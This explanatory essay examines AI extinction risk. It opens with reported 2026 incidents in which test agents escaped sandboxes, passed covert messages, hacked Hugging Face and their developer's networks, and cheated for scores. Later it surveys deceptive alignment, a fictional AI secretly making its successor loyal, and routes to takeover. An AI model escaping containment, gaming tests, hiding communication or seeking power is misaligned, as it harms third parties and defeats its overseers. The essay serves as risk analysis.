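OpenAI used a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and agents on different problems were not supposed to communicate. But they could install software through one shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the agents did with that access.

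During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the shared service. On 26 May, one agent used the service to reach the internet. After heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and had regained internet access.

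They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents also got into OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator control of a group of research computers. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to uncover all of this, 54 days after the first unintended internet connection. One of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how much it mattered.

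The agents were looking for test answers. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but they had read about the test online and reasoned that the marking software would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

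Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. His account is reassuring about the agent's motive, but much less so about what a system with a harmful goal could do with the same abilities.

The 898 problems also give a rough measure of ability. Models had correctly answered each of the other 700 at least once, which is 78% of a very difficult test. No single model had this success rate, and some of the correct answers may also have come from cheating.

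OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, since the models pursued high scores instead of solving the problems as the company wanted. OpenAI describes the results as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

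Some agents stopped working on their own problems and collected passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. Researchers had long expected something like this. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that, in certain mathematical models, the best strategy tends to keep options open or gain power, whatever the final goal. The proof doesn't show that trained systems will behave that way, but OpenAI's agents did so on a small scale, to pass an exam.

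The agents also used persuasion on one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents that trust each other's instructions can do things nobody intended.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI and its security advisers for information about how the behaviour began in May and about the intrusion into OpenAI's own networks.

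### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April, its Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were told to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They were also told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests.

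Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, or about 43 break-ins per million similar runs. The rate would probably be different in another set of runs, because four of these six break-ins happened in the same test, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. The rate depends as much on how many tests people set up badly as on how the models behave.

Three models took part, and each responded differently to signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

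Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. It needed a phone number to open an account and tried several ways to get money for one, but failed. It then found a free alternative and put harmful software online, where 15 real systems ran it before an automatic security check removed it about an hour later. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and Claude used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems.

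The newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it determined that the system it had entered was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models were doing the task it had set and were mostly mistaken about where they were. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well than the other two models, because Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The incidents still differ from OpenAI's case, in which the agents got around a barrier to reach the internet. Anthropic and its partner had given the models an internet connection by mistake, so the only access the models obtained for themselves was to what they reached through it.

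The European Commission is looking into both cases. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the two companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and formally requested more information, including about environments that models cannot break out of. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Lawyers doubt that the Commission has this power, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. A research exemption is easiest to justify when the system being tested can't affect anybody outside the laboratory.

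### From a company's servers to a missile

None of the systems the agents entered was military. Hugging Face lets the public upload files, so it has to be open in ways that a missile base does not. Anthropic's models got in by using basic methods against weak security. A launch order also needs valid codes and two officers to act on it together, so getting inside a military network would not be enough for an AI to fire a weapon.

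The incidents do cast doubt on people's ability to tell whether a system is isolated. OpenAI thought its sandboxes were isolated, but it had left a shared service running through them. Anthropic and its partner believed for about three months that their tests had no internet connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Arms control advocates have proposed a physical gap between AI and launch equipment. This would make X₀ empty with respect to the missiles, but it would protect them only if someone kept checking that the gap was still there.

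Gaining access did not put the systems beyond human control in either incident, because OpenAI and Anthropic could still correct and stop them once they knew what was happening. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers, and it began stopping them on the day of the alarm. It later quarantined the main model's weights. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. But OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover what was happening, and its first repair kept the agents off the internet for only a few days.

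The 2026 agents got into ordinary systems and kept that access for days or weeks. That is far less than controlling a missile force for an hour, or much of the world's chemical industry for years.

Both companies were also testing their models without the usual safeguards, to find out what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. But AI companies run their newest and most capable models internally before releasing them, often with fewer restrictions than customers get.

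### Capable tools in human hands

An AI system doesn't need to acquire access or make plans if a person does both. Much of the theory of AI risk concerns agents that combine great ability with long-term planning and an understanding of how power would help them. People already have the planning and the understanding, but they lack the ability, which an AI tool could supply.

Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI system that is very good at breaking into computers and writing propaganda, but acts only on instructions. Officers choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and conceal the system. The agency as a whole then has everything people fear in an autonomous AI, even though the software has no goals. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, was an early and much simpler case, in which people spent years doing the planning that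 the software could not do.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept the basic point, and note that a system with little autonomy could still help a harmful user. If they are right, the danger could arrive sooner than we would expect from a timetable based on autonomous agents, because capable tools may come before reliable planners. Making AI systems obedient would not remove this danger, because a harmful user would want an obedient system.

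Human direction has drawbacks for the attacker, however. People can supervise only a limited number of systems at once. They also have to communicate, spend money and recruit others, which police and rival governments could detect. And most people who want power want to survive and rule over others. An AI under their control therefore seems more likely to lead to permanent disempowerment than to extinction, unless the group wanted everyone dead or a war escalated beyond anyone's control.

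AI could obtain access that nobody gave it, and this danger exists alongside the danger of people giving it access. The people in charge did not want the break-ins of 2026, and better control over who may use AI would not have prevented them.

### Systems that imitate people

Another objection is that some general-purpose systems may be safe because of how people train them. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, the AI theorists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make this case for imitation learners, which are trained to behave as a human would. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person on both counts, while an advanced imitation learner should be a good one. They argue that anyone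 who predicts a catastrophe has to show carefully how each step would go wrong, since training pushes an imitation learner towards being indistinguishable from a human.

Cohen and Hutter answer six accounts of how AI could cause human extinction. Two are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the others are by Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In most of them, part of the system has its own aims and takes over the system's behaviour. In Hubinger's version, known as deceptive alignment, a system with a different goal behaves well during training so that nobody will change it, and pursues the goal later. Cohen and Hutter consider all six implausible, but they claim only that extinction is unlikely. Some of the six are compatible with that claim, since Christiano thinks only that his argument may be correct, and Branwen presents his as a possibility worth discussing.

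When the paper appeared on an online forum, a reader who agreed with its conclusion raised a simpler problem. No human has taken over the world because no human has been able to, so we can't learn from history what a person, or a good imitation of one, would do with that much power. Another reader replied that hardly anybody would want extinction even with that much power, partly because people seek power to be admired, and there would be nobody left to admire them. This is a fairly convincing argument about extinction, but it is less reassuring about tyranny, which plenty of people have attempted on a smaller scale.

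The argument is also much weaker about access than about extinction, because humans break into computers every day and a faithful imitation of a skilled hacker would do it too. People can also run thousands of copies of an imitator at once, so the group might do something no person could, even if each copy behaved as a human would.

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their reassurance to agents that plan over the long term, or to those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success. Developers train such agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. Cohen and Hutter think regulators should restrict the spread of long-term planners while leaving imitation learners largely alone, but one system can be both. Today's language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which is a kind of imitation, and many then go through reinforcement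 learning to get better at finishing tasks. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had been through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that the cheating increased during that stage.

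## Could AI systems outlast the people who maintain them?

The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 ran on computers that people powered, cooled and repaired. RAND's fourth requirement for an AI to cause extinction is that it be able to keep operating without human support, because, as Vermeer writes in Scientific American, "even after society started to collapse, follow-up actions would be required".

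Those actions would target survivors on islands, on ships and in remote valleys. The AI would have to find and reach them, which takes sensors, vehicles and fuel. Meanwhile, the people who ran the power stations, networks and chip factories would be dead, or at home looking after their families.

To cause human extinction, an AI would only have to keep running until the last person died. But that might take years or decades, because some isolated communities could live for generations without outside help and the AI would have to find them. Unless machines had already replaced them, the people who kept its computers running would also have to be among the last to die.

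### What a data centre needs

Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, which can use as much electricity as a city. Software already does much of the routine work, but people deliver fuel, replace whatever breaks and deal with problems the designers did not foresee. Nobody has tested how long a modern data centre and its power supply would keep running without people, so the times below are rough estimates based on how operators usually equip such sites.

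| What the data centre needs | What people do | Rough time before failure without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid | Deliver fuel, balance supply and demand, repair lines | Hours to weeks, perhaps longer near a hydroelectric dam |
| Backup electricity | Refill the diesel tanks | Minutes on batteries, then one to a few days on diesel |
| Cooling | Supply water, clean filters, replace pumps | Minutes if the pumps lose power, otherwise weeks to months |
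| Network connections | Power and repair cables and exchanges | Hours to days after the grid fails |
| Spare parts | Replace chips, fans and power supplies | Months to years, with fewer computers working as time passes |
| New chips | Run the factories and their suppliers | Production stops within days, but existing chips can last for years |

The grid is the most urgent problem, since almost everything else depends on it. Coal stations need a steady supply of fuel from the stockpile. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down after a serious fault, and somebody has to restart them. A storm can bring down a power line, and with no repair crews the line stays down. Hydroelectric dams might keep generating for months, but only customers still connected to them would get power.

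An AI with its own power supply could last much longer. Solar panels often work for 25 years or more, although the electronics that convert their current usually need replacing after 10 to 15. A person or machine would also have to maintain the batteries and pumps.

Chips would probably not run out first. In 2024, Meta reported 220 interruptions caused by faulty chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, equivalent to about 9% of the chips each year. If chips failed permanently at that rate and nobody replaced them, the number still working after t years would be

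N(t) = N₀ × e^(−0.09t)

where N₀ is the number at the start. A stock of 100,000 chips would shrink to about 41,000 after ten years and 6,700 after thirty. Some of Meta's faults may have needed only a restart, which makes this estimate too pessimistic. On the other hand, old equipment tends to fail faster than new equipment, and the chips are useless once their cooling stops.

Making new chips is far harder. A chip takes roughly three months to go through a factory, and the most advanced factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, which depends on thousands of suppliers. An AI would need to replace that entire network to run for centuries, but it could run on stockpiled chips for ten or twenty years if it had power, cooling and a way to make repairs.

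### The argument from dependence

Sceptics can turn all this into a strong argument that AI is unlikely to finish off humanity:

1. AI systems depend on infrastructure that people run.
2. AI may become able to bring down civilisation before it can manage without that infrastructure.
3. The collapse would therefore stop the AI too.
4. Some people would still be alive.

This is an argument about forecasts and causes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found that these were the main sources of disagreement about existential risk among guests on a popular technology podcast.

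AI systems today do depend on the people who maintain them, with small exceptions. A modest AI model can run on a laptop with a solar panel, and a copy of a large one can sit on a disk for years. But the laptop can't track down and kill people, and the disk does nothing until someone connects it to a working computer.

The second claim is plausible too. AI systems have improved much faster at writing software than at physical work, and a software mistake is usually easier to undo than a burst pipe. But the claim is only about what may happen, and the argument fails if AI systems become independent of human maintenance first, or if a capable AI waits until it is independent. The length of any gap between capability and independence depends largely on progress in robotics.

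### How far robots have come

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model tracked the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

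*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance fell very little when the robot moved to the real production line. This is encouraging for factory owners, because robots often do worse outside the laboratory. But Google called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line moved.

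A success rate of 96% is good for sorting brackets but may be poor for a long repair. If a repair takes n actions, each with an independent probability p of success, the chance of completing them all at the first attempt is pⁿ. At 96%, a robot would complete 20 actions about 44% of the time and 100 actions less than 2% of the time. If it could retry each failed action once, it would complete all 100 about 85% of the time. This assumes that it notices every failure and that no failure causes damage. A robot can easily pick up a bracket it has dropped, but if it damages a seal on a cooling pipe, it could shut down the computers that control it.

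Some actions are also much harder than others. In July, Google DeepMind reported that its previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, controlling an Apollo robot with five-fingered hands, unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Maintenance requires putting things back together as well as taking them apart. Robots with simpler grippers did better, completing precise insertion tasks almost 90% of the time, and a machine economy would not have to use humanlike hands.

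General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten household and light industrial tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

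The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra got everything right on the conveyor, the abacus and the toy piano, and every model could walk the robot to its destination. But the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none managed to leave any laundry in the washing machine.

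Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. XDOF, a robotics company, tested language models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. In two months, the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) from the technology outlet 量子位. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

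Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an even sharper change. Playground, which ranks robot-control systems, compares the best system at each date with π0, the leader in October 2024. The odds that the best system would outscore π0 on the same test doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026.

Yet on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, including the failed attempts. One attempt therefore takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50, and

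cost per completed task ≈ $11.50 / success rate

If the success rate rose to 90%, the cost would fall to about $13, even if the robot moved no faster. Playground calculates that this could happen within a year if progress continues at its pace since September. At the slower pace of the previous two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks. The faster forecast relies on less than three months of data, and most of the recent jump came from two models released within about a week of each other. The jump is a reason not to assume that robots will stay clumsy for decades, but it's a weak basis for predicting next year's success rate.

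### From sorting parts to running an economy

Neither the factory trial nor the simulated humanoid shows that robots could maintain an industrial economy. In the factory, people built the line, supplied the brackets and could step in when the robot failed. The simulated robot had no gearbox to wear out. Neither robot had to work out why an unfamiliar machine had stopped, find a replacement part or keep working for a year without a technician.

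Running an economy would also involve heavy and dangerous work, such as mining copper, moving transformers that weigh hundreds of tonnes and repairing high-voltage lines in bad weather. Special-purpose machines would suit much of this work better than humanoids. Machines already do most of the production in chip factories, so a humanoid's trouble with laundry is weak evidence about whether these factories could run with fewer people. People there mainly do maintenance and deal with unexpected problems, which neither test measured.

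Robots also have to be replaced. Let L be the number of years a robot works, and let W be the robot-years of labour needed to replace it, including its share of the labour in mines, power stations and chip factories. A robot economy can sustain itself only if

W < L

Nobody knows how much labour it would take to replace a robot or how long a robot would last. If replacing a robot took two robot-years of labour and each robot lasted five years, 40% of the robot workforce would be busy making replacements, and the rest could do other things, including hunting survivors. But if there is even one essential job that robots cannot do, the economy will last only until the stockpile of whatever that job produced runs out, no matter how much robot labour is available.

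Robots that depend on a language model in a distant data centre can't repair the data centre if it fails, because they stop working too. A long power cut could stop both, with nobody left to restart them. Smaller models on board the robots could reduce this problem if they were good enough to carry out the repairs.

### Would a collapse stop the AI?

If an AI brought down civilisation tomorrow, it would almost certainly lose most of its computers within weeks. Whether it lost all of them would depend partly on the kind of disaster. A pandemic would kill the staff but leave the equipment intact. A nuclear war would destroy power lines and cities, and its smoke would weaken solar power after other electricity had failed. Extreme heat would make cooling harder.

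Survivors might also keep some of the infrastructure going. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, 82 million people would be left, probably including many electricians and engineers. They would want electricity for pumps, hospitals and refrigerators, so some would try to restart a dam or repair a local grid. A data centre on that grid could regain power too. An AI that hid its part in the disaster might offer useful advice about the repairs.

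This help would keep the AI running only while enough people were alive to provide it. An AI without capable robots could kill many of the survivors but would still depend on the others. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest at the final stage of an extermination, when too few people are left to run the infrastructure but the AI has not yet killed them all.

Greenhouse gases are a partial exception. If an AI had already released enough of the powerful gases in RAND's third scenario, the planet would keep heating after the last data centre failed. The AI would need to keep the chemical plants running until it had released enough, perhaps while society was collapsing, but it would not need to search for survivors afterwards. The claim that some people would still be alive is also weakest in this case.

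The argument also doesn't show that an AI would avoid causing a collapse. An AI that aimed to keep running would have a reason not to destroy the power stations it relied on. But it might wrongly believe that it could manage without people, or it might be following the orders of a group that didn't care whether the AI survived. Its dependence on people would then limit how many it could kill, but billions might already be dead by the time it stopped working.

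The argument is weakest on timing. It assumes that the disaster comes while AI still needs human labour, but an AI that understood this need could cooperate with people until robots could do the work. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI already in control would be in no hurry.

### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes an AI that waits in this way. They wrote it by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. In one of its two endings, the United States races against China and everyone dies. In the other, the United States slows down and brings in outside oversight.

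In AI 2027, a fictional American company finds signs that its best AI is misaligned but keeps using it for fear of falling behind in the AI race. The AI helps design its successor and secretly makes it loyal to itself. The government then deploys the successor widely and builds robots for it. The successor releases a biological weapon only when "a sufficient number of robots have been built", and continues industrialising after everyone is dead.

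| Step in the race ending | Does it depend on a human grant? |
|---|---|
| The company keeps using an AI that shows signs of misalignment | Yes, despite the warnings |
| The AI secretly makes its successor loyal to itself | Partly: people let it do the research, but not for this purpose |
| Government and industry put the successor to work widely | Yes, with the AI's encouragement |
| The United States builds robots and factories for the AI to run | Yes, for the sake of growth and competition with China |
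| The AI releases the weapon | No, but it relies on earlier grants |
| Robots keep industry going afterwards | No further grant, since nobody is left to give one |

In this story, the AI barely needs to break into anything. It is very persuasive, but people are easy to persuade because a wide rollout is "what the humans wanted to do anyways". They know what they are handing over but are wrong about what the AI will do with it.

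The order of events also avoids the sceptical objection, because by the time society collapses, robots have already replaced the workers the AI would have needed to keep running. Years of apparently successful economic policy meet RAND's fourth requirement. People would have a chance to intervene, because nobody can build a robot economy in secret. But the factories would be legal, profitable and popular, so a government might see little reason to stop building them.

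*AI 2027* allows for physical industry moving more slowly than software. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. In the scenario, AI overcomes the limits on its own progress mainly through better software. Superhuman AI therefore arrives before a robot economy, as the sceptical argument supposes, but then uses its lead to help people build one.

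Critics have mainly attacked the scenario's dates. In 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that one of the forecasting models behind it used a growth curve with little empirical support, which produced very fast progress from almost any starting point. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. The criticism matters for anyone who treats 2027 as a deadline, but much less for the order of events, since an AI could wait for robots in 2040 as easily as in 2030.

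Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. If AI can transform medicine and manufacturing within a few years, people should also have far better protection against disease by the time the AI attacks. This is a serious gap in the story, but the defences would help only if people installed them in time and did not leave the same AI in charge of them. In the race ending, people trust that AI with nearly everything.

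Others doubt that companies and governments would adopt AI so fast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies take decades to spread because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. If they are right, people would have much longer to notice problems with the AI before they depended on it. The robotics results of late 2026 don't refute this, because even after a robot can do a job in a test, selling it, insuring it and certifying it as safe may take years.

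By the end of 2025, *AI 2027* had moved its central forecasts for the main AI milestones back by a few years, to around 2030 or later. A delay would give researchers more time to make AI systems safe. It would also give robots more time to improve, so a dangerous AI that arrived later might depend on people for a shorter period, or hardly at all.

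## Would taking control be enough?

An AI that could wait for robots could also take control long before it killed anyone. RAND's team found that none of the weapons it studied would easily kill everyone, but it considered attacks on a world that people still governed. An AI that already governed the world could disarm its opponents, build whatever it needed and cause human extinction decades later.

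In its 2025 reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their future subjects. They kill or frighten enough people that the rest stop resisting. An AI might therefore need to kill far fewer people to take control than to cause extinction, and extinction could then follow by any means and at any pace.

The earlier formula, P(extinction and F) = P(F) × (1 − Q), also applies when F is a lasting takeover by AI. Q, the chance that humanity escapes extinction afterwards, would depend mainly on the AI's goals rather than on soot and harvests. The AI could search one island after another and stop survivors from regrouping.

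A defender of the reply added that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That much time makes even a small risk large. If the AI had a chance *h* of causing extinction in any given century, the chance that it would do so within *n* centuries would be

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With *h* at 1%, this comes to 63% after 10,000 years. But the formula assumes that the AI always has some chance of trying to kill everyone. If there is a 50% chance that it never has a reason to, the total can't rise above 50%, however long the AI rules.

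### The Rotterdam example

The Observatory cites as evidence the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered.

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

The Observatory rounds this to 0.01%. That figure leaves out the rest of the five-day campaign, which killed roughly 2,300 Dutch soldiers and more than 2,000 civilians, including those in Rotterdam. Counting all of them raises the share to about 0.05%, which is still tiny.

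But deaths alone don't make people surrender. Covid-19 killed a larger share of the world's population than the bombing killed of the Dutch population, and no government gave up power because of it. German bombers killed about 43,000 people in Britain during the Blitz, or 0.09% of the population, and Britain fought on. The difference was that Germany had no army in Britain. In the Netherlands, its tanks had already reached the south of Rotterdam, and its commanders were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. A reader of The Argument, an American online magazine, argued that bombing has won a war only once, when there was also a threat of invasion.

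An AI would therefore need something that could do the work of an occupying army. Robots might do it one day. The Observatory suggests that an AI could also steal money and hire people, or manipulate what the public reads and believes until it no longer wanted to resist. Either would be a takeover with human help. The Dutch also had reason to think that most of them would survive surrender, whereas people who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have nothing to gain by giving in. So the AI would have to hide its aim, as RAND assumes in its list of requirements.

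The occupation that followed the surrender supports the Observatory better than the surrender itself does. The occupiers murdered about three quarters of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, with the help of population registers and cooperative officials. Control made mass murder far easier than it would have been from the air. Even so, thousands of people survived in hiding in a small, flat country full of police. But the occupiers had only five years before Allied armies drove them out, and no outside army could free the whole world from an AI.

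Another reader of the Observatory's reply complained that it changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might kill everyone. That is true, but RAND's title is about extinction risk from AI, which would include a takeover followed by extinction. The same reader also asked for a concrete strategy that an AI could use. This complaint is harder to answer, because RAND said that one convincing scenario would disprove its hypothesis, and the Observatory didn't describe one. It didn't explain how an AI would get from frightening people to ruling them for decades, and it admitted that its argument was speculative.

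### Why Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is a mistake to ask for an exact strategy. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humanity collectively, it will kill everyone.

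*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes hard calls from easy calls, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, explains in his review of the book. A hard call is a prediction about the path events will take, which small changes could alter, while an easy call is about where they end up. For example, nobody can predict how each molecule in an ice cube will move, but it will melt in a cup of water. Similarly, nobody can predict every move the chess program Stockfish will make, but it will beat almost anyone who plays it.

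Yudkowsky and Soares tell one extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, warns readers not to treat it as a forecast, because a story made of plausible steps can still be very unlikely. A story with 20 steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about a 1% chance of coming true. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is likely because so many other stories also end in extinction.

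Adler divides their case into three claims:

1. A superintelligence built with today's methods would have goals its makers did not intend.
2. It could achieve those goals best without thriving humans around.
3. It would be capable of killing everyone, whatever reasonable precautions people had taken.

To support its first claim, the book compares AI training with evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for fat and sugar because such food kept their ancestors alive, but nobody could have predicted from this that people would want it frozen, as ice cream. Training might likewise give an AI goals that only loosely resemble what its developers wanted.

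Engineers normally correct such surprises by trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI developers would not get a second try. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that aligning superintelligence is impossible, but they want a treaty that stops its development until researchers know how to align it.

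### Extinction as a side effect

The second claim doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes Yudkowsky comparing people to ants whose heap is where somebody wants to build a skyscraper. The builders aren't trying to kill the ants. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

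An AI might cause human extinction without intending to, despite RAND's finding that somebody would have to seek extinction deliberately. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that uses up the Earth itself, leaving people no refuge.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen without a weapon. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, almost all of which ends up as heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, this is only 0.04 watts per square metre. A doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre, which eventually warms the planet by S, or 2.5 to 4 °C. Suppose that a machine economy used *n* times as much energy as people do now, from a source such as nuclear fusion that adds heat the Earth would not otherwise receive. The warming would be roughly

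ΔT ≈ (0.04 × n / 4) × S = 0.01 × n × S

At 1,000 times today's energy use, the formula gives 25 to 40 °C of warming, which would probably leave nowhere for people to live without artificial cooling. Energy use would reach that level after ten doublings, which would take about 350 years at 2% annual growth, or ten years if it doubled every year. The formula becomes unreliable at such temperatures, and an AI might move its industry into space or limit the heat to protect its own machines. But machines can tolerate conditions that people can't, so it might not limit the heat enough for people to survive.

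The argument also assumes a great deal, because an AI could have such an effect only after it had an industrial economy that grew without human labour. Today's robots are far from able to support one.

The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI could harvest energy from the Earth's biosphere as well as the sun, even though the sun has far more, as long as it got more energy out of the biosphere than it spent. The essay also argues that an AI might kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they might build a second that could compete with the first. An AI with this motive would kill people deliberately, as a means to something else. It would not have to hunt down survivors who could no longer build a rival, such as those in a fishing village.

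### What critics answer

The prediction that a superintelligence would win rests on argument alone, because nobody has seen one. By contrast, we can predict that ice will melt in warm water, or that the chess engine Stockfish will win, from many past cases. Even Stockfish wins reliably only when it starts with enough pieces. If it had just a king against a king and a queen, an ordinary club player would beat it. Intelligence helps most when there is something to work with, which for an AI means access.

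According to Adler, the journalist Timothy B. Lee fully accepts that an AI will probably escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and cause significant damage. But Lee doubts that it could cause human extinction, partly because he doubts that such high intelligence makes that much difference.

Readers of The Argument made the same objection in response to its review of the book. One pointed out that people would love to eradicate *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, but are nowhere close to doing so. He added that brilliant academics don't run the country. Another replied that differences in intelligence between people are small enough for other advantages to outweigh them, but that an AI might be much further ahead of everyone.

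Humans have tried and failed to exterminate mosquitoes, so a cleverer species can fail to wipe out a numerous and scattered one. People are also widely scattered, but they breed far more slowly than mosquitoes. Polynesian settlers in New Zealand hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds that also bred slowly, to extinction within about two centuries, without meaning to and without modern technology. Unlike moa, though, humans can work out what is happening to them and respond.

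*The problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject from MIRI, argues that not knowing an AI's plans shouldn't reassure us, because most states of the world it could aim for are "incompatible with human life". That may be true, but developers don't choose goals at random. Training might make some goals far more likely than others, and Cohen and Hutter think that training a system to imitate people would steer it away from causing human extinction.

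Much depends on whether the AI would care about people at all. The food that 8.2 billion people eat supplies them with about 0.8 trillion watts, which is 0.004% of the energy that an economy 1,000 times the size of today's would use. Growing the food and keeping the climate bearable would take much more energy, but perhaps still a small share of the total. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore keep them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in the online resources for chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI is unlikely to care even that much. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence. Today's models learn from human writing and often behave considerately, but it is unclear whether they are a good guide.

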